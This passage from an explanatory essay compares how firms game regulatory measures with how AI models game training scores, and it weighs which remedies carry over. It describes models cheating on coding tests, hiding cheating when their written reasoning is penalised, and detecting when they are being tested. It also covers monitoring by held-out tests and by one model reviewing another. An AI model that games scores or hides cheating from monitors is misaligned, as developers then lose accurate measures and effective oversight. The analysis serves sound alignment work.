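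Governments can use broad standards that officials apply to each case with judgement. For example, an authority could ask whether a licence combined with mass hiring amounts to a merger, whatever the contract calls it, as the UK's competition authority did with Microsoft and Inflection. Restructuring helps a firm much less against such a standard than against a threshold, but honest firms find it harder to predict how the standard will apply to them, and officials must spend time on each case.

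Standards also depend on officials who are willing to act, and Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors acted too late. Heim and Koessler propose using a compute threshold only to select AI models for testing, which reserves judgement for the cases where it matters most.

### Which remedies carry over to AI models

These remedies assume an agent who responds to incentives, and AI models do so differently from firms. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the score a developer gives a model to an employment contract. Ideally, a contract would specify what to do in every possible situation, which economists call a complete contingent contract (*Learning from Learning Machines*, 2020). Real contracts leave gaps, and so do the scores developers use in training.

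People usually fill gaps in a contract sensibly. A removal company's contract might pay for emptying a house by noon and not mention the neighbour's bicycle lying in the drive. The driver moves the bicycle because of the law, the firm's reputation and ordinary decency. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI that could fill gaps as people do, by connecting its instructions with the surrounding laws and customs.

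Firms and AI models are less alike in their aims. A firm seeks profit whatever the regulator measures, and it will return to its old behaviour if the measure is dropped, as British banks did when the corset ended. A model's habits come partly from training on the score and can persist after the score is removed, as ChatGPT's mentions of goblins did, so a bad measure may do more lasting damage to a model than to a firm.

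In the Holmstrom and Milgrom model, an agent who already wants what the employer wants needs no bonus. A legislature cannot make a firm care about its workers' safety, but an AI developer can try to train a model to care about the right things. Anthropic's training on advice about ethical dilemmas is one such attempt. However, the developer needs another test to check whether the training worked.

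Penalties also affect firms and AI models differently. A firm that faces a €1 million fine and a 5% chance of being caught can calculate that cheating will cost it €50,000 on average, and may decide not to cheat without ever being fined. A model in training learns from a penalty only when the developer catches it cheating. The penalty makes the detected behaviour less likely, but it may not reduce better-hidden cheating and may even encourage it, as happened when developers penalised signs of cheating in models' written reasoning. After release, nobody can fine a model, and legal penalties fall on the company that built or used it.

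AI models are mostly easier to inspect than firms. A developer can put identical copies of a model into the same situation a thousand times and change one detail, whereas nobody can rerun 2002 in France without the 50-employee threshold. The developer could use these tests to measure how easily a model can fake each part of a score, as Björkegren and colleagues did with phone users over about 16 weeks. The advantage shrinks if the model can detect that it is being tested, since few firms can detect when an inspector is comparing their records with someone else's.

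Models also find loopholes faster than the banks under the corset did. A model may make thousands of attempts in one training run, and training reinforces any loophole that scores well. But developers can correct mistakes faster than legislatures can. They can return to an earlier version of the model, fix the score and train again, whereas France took years to change how it counted employees. This no longer works once they have published the model's weights, because anyone may keep a copy.

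The remedy of relying less on a weak measure applies almost directly to machine learning. Stopping training early works much like Frankel and Kartik's flatter rule, since both leave some of the measure's information unused to avoid the errors that come from relying on it more heavily. It also has the same drawback, because a developer who sees the score still rising will be tempted to continue.

Slopes are harder to apply to tests of AI models. A coding test that gives 1 point for a pass and 0 for a failure is a notch, and a model that cannot solve the problem can gain a point by cheating. Giving half a point for honestly reporting failure would halve that gain, but a model with a 40% chance of solving the problem would then score more by giving up. If the credit were 0.2 points, giving up would score more only when the model's chance of success was below 20%, but cheating would still gain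 it 0.8 points.

Choosing between two scores by coin toss should do little to prevent gaming when training an AI model. A cautious worker would spread his effort across both to avoid a bad outcome, but standard training methods raise the average score, which is the same as if each score counted for half. Secrecy is more useful. A model cannot train directly on a test that the developer never uses for training, so the developer can set some tests aside and look at the results rarely. Each time the developer changes the training because of a result, that test becomes less independent of the training.

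Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedies, limiting what agents can do and dividing up their tasks, seem well suited to AI. A developer can cut off internet access during a coding test so that a model cannot look up the answer, which is far easier than stopping a company from opening a subsidiary. It can also have one model write a program and another write the tests, so that neither can raise its own score by weakening the tests. But a model without internet access may behave differently from one in ordinary use, and two models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

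Human judgement transfers least well to AI models, because they produce more answers than people can read. If a model gives a million answers a day and the developer's staff can read 200 of them carefully, they see one in 5,000. A developer can have another model read the rest, but that model's verdict is also a score, and training on it would create the same pressure to game it as with any other score.
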